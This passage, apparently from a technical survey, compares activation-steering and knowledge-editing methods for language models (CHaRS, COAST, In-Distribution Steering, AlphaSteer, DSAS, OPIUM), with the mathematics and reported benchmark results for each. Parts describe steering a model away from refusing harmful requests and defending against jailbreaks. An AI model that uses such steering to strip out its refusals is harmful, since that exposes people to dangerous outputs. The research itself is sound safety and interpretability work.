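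CHaRS finds clusters in the undesired and desired activations separately, with centres aᵢ and bⱼ. It then computes a transport plan, which specifies the share Pᵢⱼ of the activations that should go from cluster i to cluster j so that the total squared distance is small. An extra term spreads the plan over more pairs of clusters. An activation h moves by a weighted average of the vectors bⱼ − aᵢ, with weights proportional to

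Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Nearby clusters therefore count more. In the example, the optimal plan leaves the activations at 0 in place, sends four fifths of those at 10 to 0, and leaves the rest at 10. CHaRS cannot split identical activations, so with a narrow kernel it moves all of those at 10 by the average shift of −8, to 2, where again there are no desired activations. The method works best when each undesired cluster has one clear counterpart.

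With a very wide kernel, the cluster weights depend only on the plan, and the weighted average becomes exactly the difference of means. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) therefore asks how much of what CHaRS does is still mean-difference steering. Abdullaev and colleagues set the width from the median squared distance between the activation and the cluster centres. If σ² equals that median, a centre at half the median squared distance gets only 1.28 times the weight of one at the median, so the correction for clusters may be mild. The weights also sum to 1 even when an activation is far from every cluster, so unrelated text still receives a full-sized edit.

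They compared CHaRS with Activation Transport on toxicity, fitting the layers in order for both methods.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Gemma2-2B | Activation Transport | 0.67 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| Gemma2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Llama3-8B | Activation Transport | 1.93 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
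| Llama3-8B | CHaRS | 1.23 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Activation Transport | 1.80 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

CHaRS produces less toxic text on all three models, even though it shifts clusters without adjusting for differences in their spread. Also matching the variance of each coordinate within clusters did not improve results, possibly because each cluster has too few examples to estimate the variance reliably.

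The transport plan may matter less than the clusters themselves. One test steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests, using 104 prompts. With the best number of clusters for each method, the transport plan succeeded on 95.19 per cent of prompts and matching each cluster to its nearest neighbour succeeded on 94.23 per cent, a difference of one prompt. Using a single cluster, which is the same as mean-difference steering, succeeded on 91.35 per cent.

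Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that CHaRS does not reduce general language ability in the toxicity test, but on every model it has slightly higher perplexity and slightly lower MMLU accuracy than Activation Transport. Some of its advantage could therefore come from a stronger edit. Measuring how much the clusters contribute would require a comparison at equal perplexity.

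## Weighting an edit by the covariance or by its inverse

Engineers can only compare edits by perplexity after they have run the edited model. A quadratic cost scores the edit itself:

uᵀMu,

where u is the change to one activation and the symmetric matrix M sets the price of each direction. If M is the identity matrix I, the cost is the squared length of u. This is the plain size penalty that gave the edit (1, c) its minimum at c = 0 in the earlier example. It charges the same for a step of length 1 whether natural activations vary widely in that direction or hardly at all. To take natural variation into account, engineers can use the covariance matrix as M, or its inverse. The two choices have opposite effects.

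### The cheapest edit for a fixed effect

Suppose a behaviour depends on the dot product of the activation with a direction q. We can call this dot product a reading, because later layers pick up information from an activation in much the same way. We want to raise the reading by ρ at the lowest cost. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Mu, must be a multiple of q, since otherwise we could lower the cost without changing the reading. This gives

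u = ρ M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q).

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this formula with an M that measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities. They point out that any direction that changes a concept has this form for some M. Calling an edit optimal therefore means little without a reason for choosing that M.

In the (1, c) example, q is (1, 0) and ρ is 1. Let both coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The three costs are then

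- 1 + c² for M = I,
- 1 + 1.6c + c² for the covariance Σ,
- (1 − 1.6c + c²)/0.36 for its inverse Σ⁻¹.

The correlation enters the last two with opposite signs, so their minima lie on opposite sides of zero.

| Edit | Squared length (M = I) | Covariance cost (M = Σ) | Squared Mahalanobis length (M = Σ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.64 | 2.92 | 1 |
| (1, −0.8) | 1.64 | 0.36 | 8.1 |

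The edit that minimizes the covariance penalty has an inverse-covariance penalty 8.1 times the minimum, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on such ratios. For the covariance and its inverse, the limit is (κ² + 1)²/(4κ²), where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. Here κ is 1.8/0.2 = 9 and the limit is about 21. With κ = 1,000 it would be about 250,000. The two weightings give the same edit if the activations vary equally in all directions, or if q lies along one of the principal directions.

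### Changed readings and improbable states

If later layers mostly read along the directions in which activations vary, the covariance penalty measures how much an edit changes their existing readings. In the example, activations vary most along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise together. The edit (1, −0.8) changes the reading along this diagonal by 0.14 and the reading perpendicular to it by 1.27. The edit (1, 0.8) changes them by 1.27 and 0.14.

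The inverse covariance measures how improbable the edited state is. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations from their mean is 2, the number of coordinates. Adding an edit to all of them raises this average by the edit's squared Mahalanobis length, to 3 for (1, 0.8) and to 10.1 for (1, −0.8). The value 0.8 also matches natural variation, because if the activations are Gaussian, those with h₁ higher by 1 have h₂ higher by 0.8 on average. For the same reason, the difference in means between activations with high and low h₁ points along (1, 0.8), so mean-difference steering can already be close to the inverse-covariance solution.

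Covariance weighting is the better choice if the aim is control and the risk is disturbing information the model already uses, but it does little to stop an edit from activating dormant pathways. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the dormant coordinate has no natural variance, so covariance weighting adds no penalty for switching it on, while inverse covariance weighting would make the penalty infinite. Interpretability researchers who want to know what the network does on ordinary inputs therefore have more reason to use the inverse.

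Weighting by the inverse can also fail, because it only lightly penalizes common kinds of variation. If activations vary mainly with the topic of the text, an edit that changes a recipe's activations into those of a football report may have a small Mahalanobis length. Each resulting activation would be plausible, but almost every prediction would be wrong for the original text.

Neither weighting specifically protects h₂. In the earlier yes-or-no task, where the answer depends on the sign of h₂, the edit (1, −0.8) flips the answer for an input with h₂ = 0.5, and (1, 0.8) flips it for one with h₂ = −0.5. Of the three edits, only (1, 0) never flips the answer, because it leaves h₂ unchanged. To get that edit, engineers would have to penalize changes to h₂ heavily or forbid them with a null-space constraint.

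### COAST: limiting changes along other features

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* introduces COAST, a steering method that uses the second-moment matrix as M. The method first rescales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x that also has length 1 and has a chosen cosine α with d:

‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α.

Every other feature of the text, such as its language or tone, has its own direction f, and the edit changes its reading by fᵀ(x − h). The collateral damage is the average squared change over these non-target features:

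E[(fᵀ(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ E[ffᵀ] (x − h).

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so E[ffᵀ] is unknown. Engineers could train a sparse autoencoder and weight each feature it finds by the feature's average squared strength on ordinary text. This requires an autoencoder for every layer and leaves out the tendency of some features to occur together. If an activation is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths cᵢ, the second-moment matrix includes both effects:

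E[hhᵀ] = Σᵢ E[cᵢ²] fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ] fᵢfⱼᵀ.

COAST uses this matrix, and its reference distribution is the activations from 100,000 tokens of C4, a collection of web text. With this matrix, the penalty weights each feature by its average squared strength, so a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 gets a ten-thousandth of the weight of an equally strong feature that is always present. The penalty therefore does very little to stop an edit from disturbing rare but important features.

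The edit with the smallest penalty also depends on whether M accounts for the mean. For the four activations in the first example, whose coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, that edit is again (1, −0.8) when M is their covariance, but it is (1, −2) when M is their second-moment matrix. With the second-moment matrix, most of the penalty comes from the change in the dot product with the mean, and a more negative c keeps that change small.

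### Descent on a sphere

With only two coordinates, the conditions on length and alignment leave at most two possible points, which is why the (1, c) example ignores the condition on length. With p coordinates, the allowed points form a sphere of p − 2 dimensions, like a circle of latitude on a globe with d at the pole. Its centre is αd and its radius is r = √(1 − α²). COAST searches this sphere in five steps:

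1. Rotate h directly towards or away from d until its cosine with d is α. This rotation is known as Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), and for M = I it is already the cheapest edit.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost, 2M(x − h), after dividing M by its largest eigenvalue.
3. Remove the parts of the gradient that would change the length or the alignment, which leaves a vector g.
4. Move along the sphere against g by an angle τ = η‖g‖/r, where η is the step size:

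   x → αd + (x − αd) cos τ − r (g/‖g‖) sin τ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 if desired, then restore the activation's original length.

For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and α = 0.6. Let M have ones on its diagonal and an entry of 0.8 linking the first and third coordinates. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a penalty of 0.40. The best point is about (0.6, 0.72, −0.35), with a penalty of 0.23. As in the two-coordinate example, the correlated coordinate moves in the opposite direction to the first. One COAST step with η = 0.3 reaches (0.6, 0.78, −0.16) and lowers the penalty to 0.28.

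The paper proves that continuous descent from the Slerp point reaches the global minimum. The experiments take only one step, with η = 0.3, so the proof does not describe them exactly. One step also has little effect in directions with small eigenvalues. If the mean activation dominates the second-moment matrix, the correction mostly preserves alignment with that mean. But taking one step avoids the exact solution's matrix inverse, which would amplify errors in the small eigenvalues.

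### What COAST preserved

The COAST experiments steered four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to change how they respond to one class of requests. The tests for side effects used 100 questions from each of six general benchmarks.

The researchers varied the strength of COAST and of ordinary vector addition on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared average collateral damage with accuracy. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark, which supports using collateral damage as a warning sign. But a stronger edit is larger by almost any measure, and the researchers did not report how plain squared length correlates with accuracy. The result therefore does not show that the second-moment weighting predicts accuracy loss better than squared length does.

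At equal steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than that of vector addition. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, vector addition reduced the model's performance by 10 to 20 per cent when it succeeded on 30 to 40 per cent of requests. But COAST differs from vector addition in several ways, including its fixed length. The comparison with Slerp isolates the effect of the weighting because COAST and Slerp satisfy the same conditions. The table averages over all steering strengths.

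| Model | Success, Slerp (%) | Success, COAST (%) | Accuracy, Slerp (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) | Perplexity, Slerp | Perplexity, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 | 6.60 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 | 5.67 | 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

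The weighting raised success by 2.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B and changed it by less than one point on the other models. Accuracy changed by at most 0.33 points. Most of the advantage over vector addition therefore comes from features that COAST shares with Slerp. The researchers suggest that Slerp sometimes does better because COAST's step size was too large. The step size could also have been too small, since a single step may stop well short of the optimum.

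Both methods set each token's target cosine to α times the absolute value of its activation's original cosine with d. Since α lies between −1 and 1, the edit can weaken or reverse an existing alignment but never increase its magnitude. A token with almost no alignment therefore hardly changes. This probably protects unrelated text, but it also means the experiments provide little evidence about strengthening a feature that is barely present.

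COAST reduced generation speed by 0.9 to 4.0 per cent compared with the unsteered model, and by less than 1.5 per cent compared with Slerp. Its memory use is a bigger drawback. The method edits two places in each layer and needs a separate matrix for each place. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, that is 64 matrices, or about 4.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

The penalty on a single edit also doesn't measure how damage accumulates over a text. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied COAST and vector addition to four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, on tasks such as controlling politeness or the format of an answer. Starting at the last token of the prompt, they either steered throughout generation or stopped after one or five tokens. The short interventions generally preserved more accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions and kept much of the control, although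 steering throughout sometimes gave better control. Even if each edit has a lower penalty, researchers still have to choose how many tokens to edit.

### In-Distribution Steering: a limit on Mahalanobis distance

*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS) uses the inverse covariance to limit steering strength rather than as a penalty to minimise. Its reference distribution consists of activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. The direction v is the usual difference of means, so the inverse covariance affects only the size of the edit.

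To make the covariance small enough to estimate, IDS applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the desired and undesired activations together and keeps enough directions to cover 40 per cent of the variance. In this reduced space it computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the desired class. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of the Mahalanobis distances. For each activation, IDS then finds the largest strength m that satisfies

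d(h + mv)² ≤ ε²,

where d is the Mahalanobis distance to μ after the projection.

To solve this, factor the covariance as Σ = LLᵀ, and let P be the matrix that projects onto the retained directions. Multiplying by L⁻¹ turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. With z = L⁻¹(Ph − μ), where h and μ have the same origin, and w = L⁻¹Pv, the condition becomes ‖z + mw‖² ≤ ε², or

am² + bm + c ≤ 0,

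with a = ‖w‖², b = 2w·z and c = ‖z‖² − ε². The largest allowed strength is the larger root:

m = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a.

If b² − 4ac is negative, no strength satisfies the limit, because the line along v misses the region. IDS still applies the edit, using m = −b/2a, the strength that minimizes the distance, even though the result lies outside the limit. Suppose the desired activations are Gaussian with mean (0, 0), unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, which gives a limit of 2.45. Steering from (−3, 3) along (1, 0) comes closest at (2.4, 3), where the distance is 3.

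When the limit can be met, choosing the largest strength that meets it moves every activation exactly to the limit. For example, if the desired activations are one-dimensional with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, and v is 3, the upper limit is 3.98. IDS moves an activation at 0 to 3.98 with a strength of 1.33, one at 2 with a strength of 0.66, and even one already at the desired mean with a strength of 0.33. Each result is acceptable on its own, but together they have no variance, which a penalty on whole-batch covariance would detect.

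### How IDS performed

The experiments used six chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and seven datasets: spam detection, MMLU and five sets of questions about behaviours such as refusal and short-sighted choices. The score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrects. If steering makes the answers worse overall, the score is instead the share of desired answers that it spoils, written as a negative number. The other methods were vector addition with a fixed strength of 1 or 1.5 and MERA, which sets its strength with a linear probe. The table gives each method's average rank among the four, where 1 is best.

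| Method | Success, single-token answers | Success, open-ended text | Perplexity, open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 1.67 | 1.39 | 2.72 |
| MERA | 1.93 | 2.39 | 3.44 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 2.39 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 3.07 | 2.83 | 2.06 |

IDS was the most successful method on both kinds of task. On open-ended text it ranked third of four for perplexity, and its perplexity was 3 to 23 per cent higher than with a fixed strength of 1, depending on the model. MERA's perplexity was far higher in some cases, averaging 11.93 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4.60 for IDS. The researchers had calibrated MERA's threshold on the spam data alone, so calibrating it separately for each task might have prevented some of these failures.

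The results support the claim that IDS avoids collapse while steering strongly, but they don't establish that it preserves fluency better than a fixed strength. On Gemma-2-2B, the average strength over all layers and positions was between 0.12 and 0.33 for IDS, depending on the dataset, and 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. IDS's higher success may be partly due to stronger steering. A test at equal average strength would show how much adapting the strength to each activation contributes.

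In an ablation on Gemma-2-2B, keeping 30 to 42 per cent of the variance gave the best and most stable success. Keeping more made the distance less reliable. However, a low-rank estimate that keeps less than half the variance can miss unusual states in the discarded directions. Loosening the distance limit slightly improved success, but the ablation did not report perplexity, so it doesn't show how much the limit helps preserve coherence. The reference activations also come only from the last prompt token, while the method steers generated tokens as well, and the natural distribution of those tokens' activations may differ.

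Neither *In-Distribution Steering* nor *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* tests its weighting against the other's, so there is no direct evidence about which one prevents more damage.

### The instability of an inverse covariance

Small errors in a covariance matrix can become large errors in its inverse. Suppose the true correlation in the (1, c) example is 0.8 but a small sample gives 0.95. The edits that minimize the two penalties change only moderately, from c = ±0.8 to c = ±0.95. But the squared Mahalanobis length of (1, −0.8) rises from 8.1 to 32.4, because the inverse divides by the variance across the diagonal, which is now estimated as 0.05 instead of 0.2.

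In higher dimensions, this error makes new activations look unnatural. If we estimate the mean and covariance of 100 Gaussian coordinates from 200 activations, the average squared distance is about 100 for those activations and about 204 for new ones from the same distribution. A limit set at the 95th percentile of the original 200 distances would therefore reject many natural activations. Engineers can avoid this by setting the limit with activations they did not use to estimate the covariance.

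*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting unfamiliar inputs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance performed poorly when its covariance was estimated from 60 examples. It performed best when the full dataset of about 30,000 examples was used both to train the model and to estimate the covariance.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

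Σₛ = (1 − s)Σ̂ + s (tr Σ̂/p) I,

where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance, p the number of coordinates and s a number between 0 and 1. This raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes the s that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance. Another option, a ridge, adds a fixed multiple of I without rescaling Σ̂.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares these options in a classifier that recognises harmful prompts from a model's activations. At each layer, the classifier projects the activation onto Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the two class means, where Σ is the within-class covariance. The experiment tests classification rather than steering, but this direction has the same formula as the edit with the lowest penalty under covariance weighting when q is the difference of means. The table shows F1, a score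 out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Treatment of the covariance | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (difference of means) | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |
| Inverse without shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
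| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

Inverting the raw estimate lowered the score by about 25 points, while ignoring the covariance lowered it by less than one, so a bad inverse was much worse than none and even a good one helped little. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit–Wolf as especially helpful when data are scarce, but with 100 samples the fixed ridge scored 2.1 points higher. Ledoit–Wolf minimises the error in the estimated covariance, which need not minimise the error in its inverse or in the classifier.

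Shrinkage also moves both weightings towards the plain size penalty. With s = 0.5, the correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and the two solutions move from c = ±0.8 to c = ±0.4. At s = 1, both solutions are (1, 0). If a stable inverse requires heavy shrinkage, the penalty therefore uses little of the covariance.

Even when the covariance is exact, its inverse gives the least weight to directions with high variance, and those directions may carry the signal that matters. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) studies this problem in a Mahalanobis detector with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and finds limits to how far shrinkage can fix it. Similarly, a steering edit could change an important, highly variable feature and still pass the distance test.

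## Keeping activations unchanged on reference inputs

An edit can satisfy a limit on Mahalanobis distance even if it replaces one ordinary activation with another that is wrong for the text. Engineers can detect such a change by running the same input with and without the intervention and comparing the two activations. The simplest penalty based on this comparison is the average of ‖h′ − h‖² over a set of reference inputs, where h is the original activation and h′ is the edited one. Reference inputs are those on which the model's behavior should not change, such as harmless questions when the intervention is meant to produce refusals.

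In the earlier example, reversing the sign of the second coordinate left the mean and covariance unchanged. The paired penalty is 4 because every activation moves by 2.

### The mean squared change of a linear edit

Suppose the intervention adds Δh to the activation h, where Δ is a matrix. For any vector x, the trace of xxᵀ is the squared length of x. Applying this to x = Δh gives

‖Δh‖² = tr(Δ hhᵀ Δᵀ).

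Only hhᵀ varies between inputs, so the average over the reference inputs is

E‖Δh‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), with C = E[hhᵀ].

C is the second-moment matrix of the reference activations. Engineers can compute it once and then evaluate the penalty for any Δ without running the model again. For the sign reversal, Δ is diag(0, −2) and C is diag(4, 1), so the penalty is 4, as before.

If C has eigenvectors qⱼ with eigenvalues cⱼ, the penalty equals the sum of cⱼ‖Δqⱼ‖². The penalty is therefore large for an edit that responds to directions in which reference activations are large. Here the matrix weights the part of the activation that triggers the move, whereas COAST uses a second-moment matrix to weight the direction of the move.

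For example, suppose C = diag(4, 0.01) on harmless prompts, and a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1). We want to add a refusal vector r of length 1 to this activation. The edit (h₁/2)r does this, but its mean squared change on harmless prompts is 1, the same as adding r to every activation. The edit h₂r also adds r to the harmful activation, but its mean squared change on harmless prompts is only 0.01.

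A fixed steering vector v moves every activation by v, so its penalty at the steered layer is ‖v‖² for any set of reference inputs. Protecting some inputs more than others requires an edit that depends on the activation, or a penalty that compares activations at a later layer.

### From a penalty to a null-space constraint

As the penalty weight grows without limit, the edit Δ must satisfy Δqⱼ = 0 for every eigenvector qⱼ of C with a nonzero eigenvalue. The edit then acts only on the part of an activation that lies in the null space of C. Reference activations have no component in that space, so the edit leaves them unchanged no matter how strong it is.

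The constraint has to use the second-moment matrix rather than the covariance. If h₁ is 5 on every reference input, its variance is zero, so a constraint based on covariance would permit the edit h₁r, which would add 5r to every reference activation.

An exact null space rarely exists in practice, because when there are more reference inputs than coordinates, the activations usually have some component in every direction. Engineers treat small eigenvalues as zero, so the constraint is only approximate. In the example, they would treat 0.01 as zero and use the edit h₂r. A harmful prompt at (2, 0) would then get no edit, because it has no component outside the protected direction.

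### AlphaSteer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply this constraint to refusal. Jailbreak attacks disguise harmful requests so that a chat model answers them. Adding a refusal vector to every activation blocks the attacks, but it also makes the model refuse harmless questions. AlphaSteer learns a matrix Δ for each steered layer in four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts and compute their second-moment matrix.
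2. Take the eigenvectors with the smallest 60 per cent of eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects an activation onto these directions and removes the rest.
3. Record the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts as the columns of H. Let every column of R be the refusal vector r, a difference of means between refused and answered prompts.
4. Write Δ = BP and choose B to minimise ‖BPH − R‖²_F + α‖BP‖²_F, with α = 10. The second term limits overfitting.

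The last step is a regularised least-squares problem with the exact solution

B = RHᵀP(PHHᵀP + αP)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have none. While the model runs, AlphaSteer replaces h with h + mΔh, where m is the strength.

All columns of R are the same, so the solution always has the form Δ = raᵀ for some vector a. AlphaSteer therefore adds the refusal vector scaled by a single score, aᵀh. The fit makes this score close to 1 on harmful prompts, and the projection keeps it small on harmless ones.

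The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r to every activation. The refusal rate is an average over seven jailbreak attacks, none of which appear in the training data. The ability score averages four tests: answering safe questions that sound dangerous, general instruction following, and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Attacks refused, unedited (%) | Attacks refused, r everywhere (%) | Attacks refused, AlphaSteer (%) | Ability, unedited | Ability, r everywhere | Ability, AlphaSteer |
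|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 100 | 93 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 100 | 97 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 99 | 98 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer keeps nearly all of the protection and loses at most 1.7 points of ability. Each mathematics test used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the gap between AlphaSteer and the unconstrained vector is far too large to be chance. With CAST, which turns steering on when an activation crosses a similarity threshold, none of the three models solved any of the mathematics problems. For Llama, Sheng and colleagues traced this failure to a threshold that classed most mathematics prompts as harmful.

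The eigenvalue cut-off controls the tradeoff. This table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Directions left unprotected (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 67.4 |
| 30 | 92 | 67.3 |
| 60 | 93 | 67.3 |
| 90 | 98 | 63.4 |
| 99 | 99 | 42.1 |

The choice of cut-off hardly matters between 30 and 60 per cent. Above 60 per cent, the edit begins to respond to directions that harmless prompts use. Sheng and colleagues say the constraint guarantees that harmless activations stay nearly unaffected, but the proof covers only eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The evidence for a 60 per cent cut-off is therefore empirical.

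The refusal rate can also depend heavily on the steering strength. On one attack that flips the characters in a request, the model steered with AlphaSteer refused 2 per cent of prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49 per cent at 0.45 and 99 per cent at 0.5. Some attacks evidently produce only a small score, which a strong edit can still amplify.

### Weaker results with few examples

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on reducing toxic text with far less training data: 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as targets and another 32 non-toxic ones as controls. Their own method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each layer to distinguish toxic from control sentences, then multiplies the edit at each token by the classifier's probability that the token's activation is toxic. DSAS works with any steering method.

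For each method, they considered only settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3 per cent, and chose the one with the lowest toxicity. The table gives the toxicity of the resulting text, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
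| Mean difference | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Mean difference with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

AlphaSteer did worse than an ordinary steering vector on two of the three models, and worse than the vector with DSAS on all three. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the number of entries in Δ grows with the square of the activation's dimension. This number overstates how flexible the fit is, since the fit reduces to one score when all targets are the same vector. But that score still has hundreds or thousands of adjustable coefficients, easily enough to fit 32 toxic sentences.

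The constraint also needs data. A few dozen harmless sentences give a second-moment matrix with only a few dozen nonzero eigenvalues, so they cannot determine which other directions to protect. If the edit then disturbs ordinary text, it has to be weakened to stay within the limits on perplexity and accuracy, which leaves more toxicity. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaSteer is a poor choice with very little data, but it doesn't contradict the refusal results, which used hundreds of times as many harmless prompts.

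The same work tests a soft paired penalty in a version where the researchers trained the DSAS gates together with LinEAS maps. Without a penalty, the gates stayed close to fully open on every input. The researchers then penalised the squared difference between each control sentence's average activation before and after the edit, summed over layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, penalty weights from 0.02 to 2 kept toxicity between 12.2 and 13.1 per cent, while MMLU accuracy rose from 59.89 to 60.55 per cent. At a weight of 50, accuracy returned to the unedited model's 60.83 per cent, but toxicity rose to 23.07 per cent, most of the way back to its unedited level. Because the penalty uses the average over a sentence's tokens, opposite changes at two tokens can cancel.

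### Protecting old associations in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace a fact, such as the name of a prime minister. Many editing methods treat an MLP layer's output matrix W as a store of associations that maps an input activation k, called a key, to a value Wk. Changing W to W + Δ changes the value by Δk, so the mean squared change on old keys is again tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C is now the second-moment matrix of those keys.

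MEMIT, a method from 2023, uses this as a soft penalty. If the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and those of R are the required changes in value, it minimises

‖ΔK − R‖²_F + β tr(ΔCΔᵀ),

which has the solution Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + βC)⁻¹. AlphaEdit (2025) replaced the penalty with a projection onto the null space of C, and AlphaSteer later adopted that projection for activations.

For a single new fact with key k and required change r, the penalised solution achieves only part of the change:

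Δk = r E/(1 + E), with E = kᵀC⁻¹k/β.

With C = diag(4, 0.01) and β = 1, a key at (2, 0) has E = 1 and gets half the required change, while a key at (0, 1) has E = 100 and gets 99% of it. Facts whose keys lie in heavily used directions are therefore harder to edit under the same penalty weight.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, use this formula to set the weight separately for each edit. They fix E and solve for the weight. Setting E to 2, for example, makes every edit achieve two thirds of its required change. When they used one weight for all edits, those with low E tended to fail but did little damage, while those with high E tended to succeed but disturbed unrelated facts more.

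They also treat common and uncommon directions differently. Their model of the keys splits C into three parts:

C = UUᵀ + bbᵀ + D,

where U holds the main directions of variation, b is the mean and D is a diagonal matrix of remaining variances. They give UUᵀ an infinite weight, which forbids any response to the main directions, and put a finite penalty on the rest. This is a null-space constraint combined with a soft penalty, whereas AlphaEdit's projection treats all the directions it leaves free alike.

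Protecting the main directions in this way can prevent recall from collapsing. After 10,000 consecutive edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B recalled none of the new facts and none of a set of unrelated ones. With the protection, it recalled 77.8 per cent of the new facts and 10.1 per cent of the unrelated ones. On GPT-J, an older model, the protection raised accuracy on unrelated facts only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent. Accuracy was 14.3 per cent before any edits, so most of the damage remained.

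Liu and colleagues also found that a larger total change on the reference keys doesn't always mean more damage. At some stages their method changed the old values more than another editor did, yet it preserved more unrelated facts. They attribute this to their method completely protecting the main directions. The trace is a useful training penalty, but it's unreliable for ranking finished edits because it counts every unit of squared change equally, whether or not the model relies on it.

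### OPIUM: two references at a later layer

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) protects selected prompts while still using one fixed steering vector. It compares activations a few layers after the steered layer, where the vector's effect depends on the prompt.

OPIUM starts from an existing vector v₀ that produces a useful behaviour but also weakens refusals. It trains a new vector v with the loss

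‖z(v) − z(v₀)‖² on utility prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on protected prompts,

where z is the last token's activation at the later layer and the argument is the vector added earlier. The first term keeps the effect of the old vector where engineers want it. The second keeps the model close to its unsteered state on harmful requests. After each training step, OPIUM rescales v to the length of v₀, because otherwise it could satisfy the second term simply by shrinking.

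For a small edit v, the change at the later layer is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives for a given prompt. The protective term is then close to λvᵀE[JᵀJ]v, a quadratic penalty whose matrix is averaged over the protected prompts. A single vector can satisfy both terms only if it affects the later layers differently on the two sets of prompts.

One experiment used a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and trained on 32 prompts of each kind. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent. OPIUM lowered it to 26.6 per cent with the best comparison layer, but only to 34.1 per cent when it compared final-layer activations. With the best settings, OPIUM brought harmful compliance below the unsteered model's level, as Aravindan and colleagues report, but several other settings on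 Qwen left it higher. The difference between 26.6 and 28.7 per cent is also within sampling error for 320 test requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate stayed below the unsteered 25.6 per cent in every reported OPIUM setting.

OPIUM was also used with the references reversed, to correct a refusal vector that made the model reject harmless questions. In this setup, it matched the refusal-steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones.

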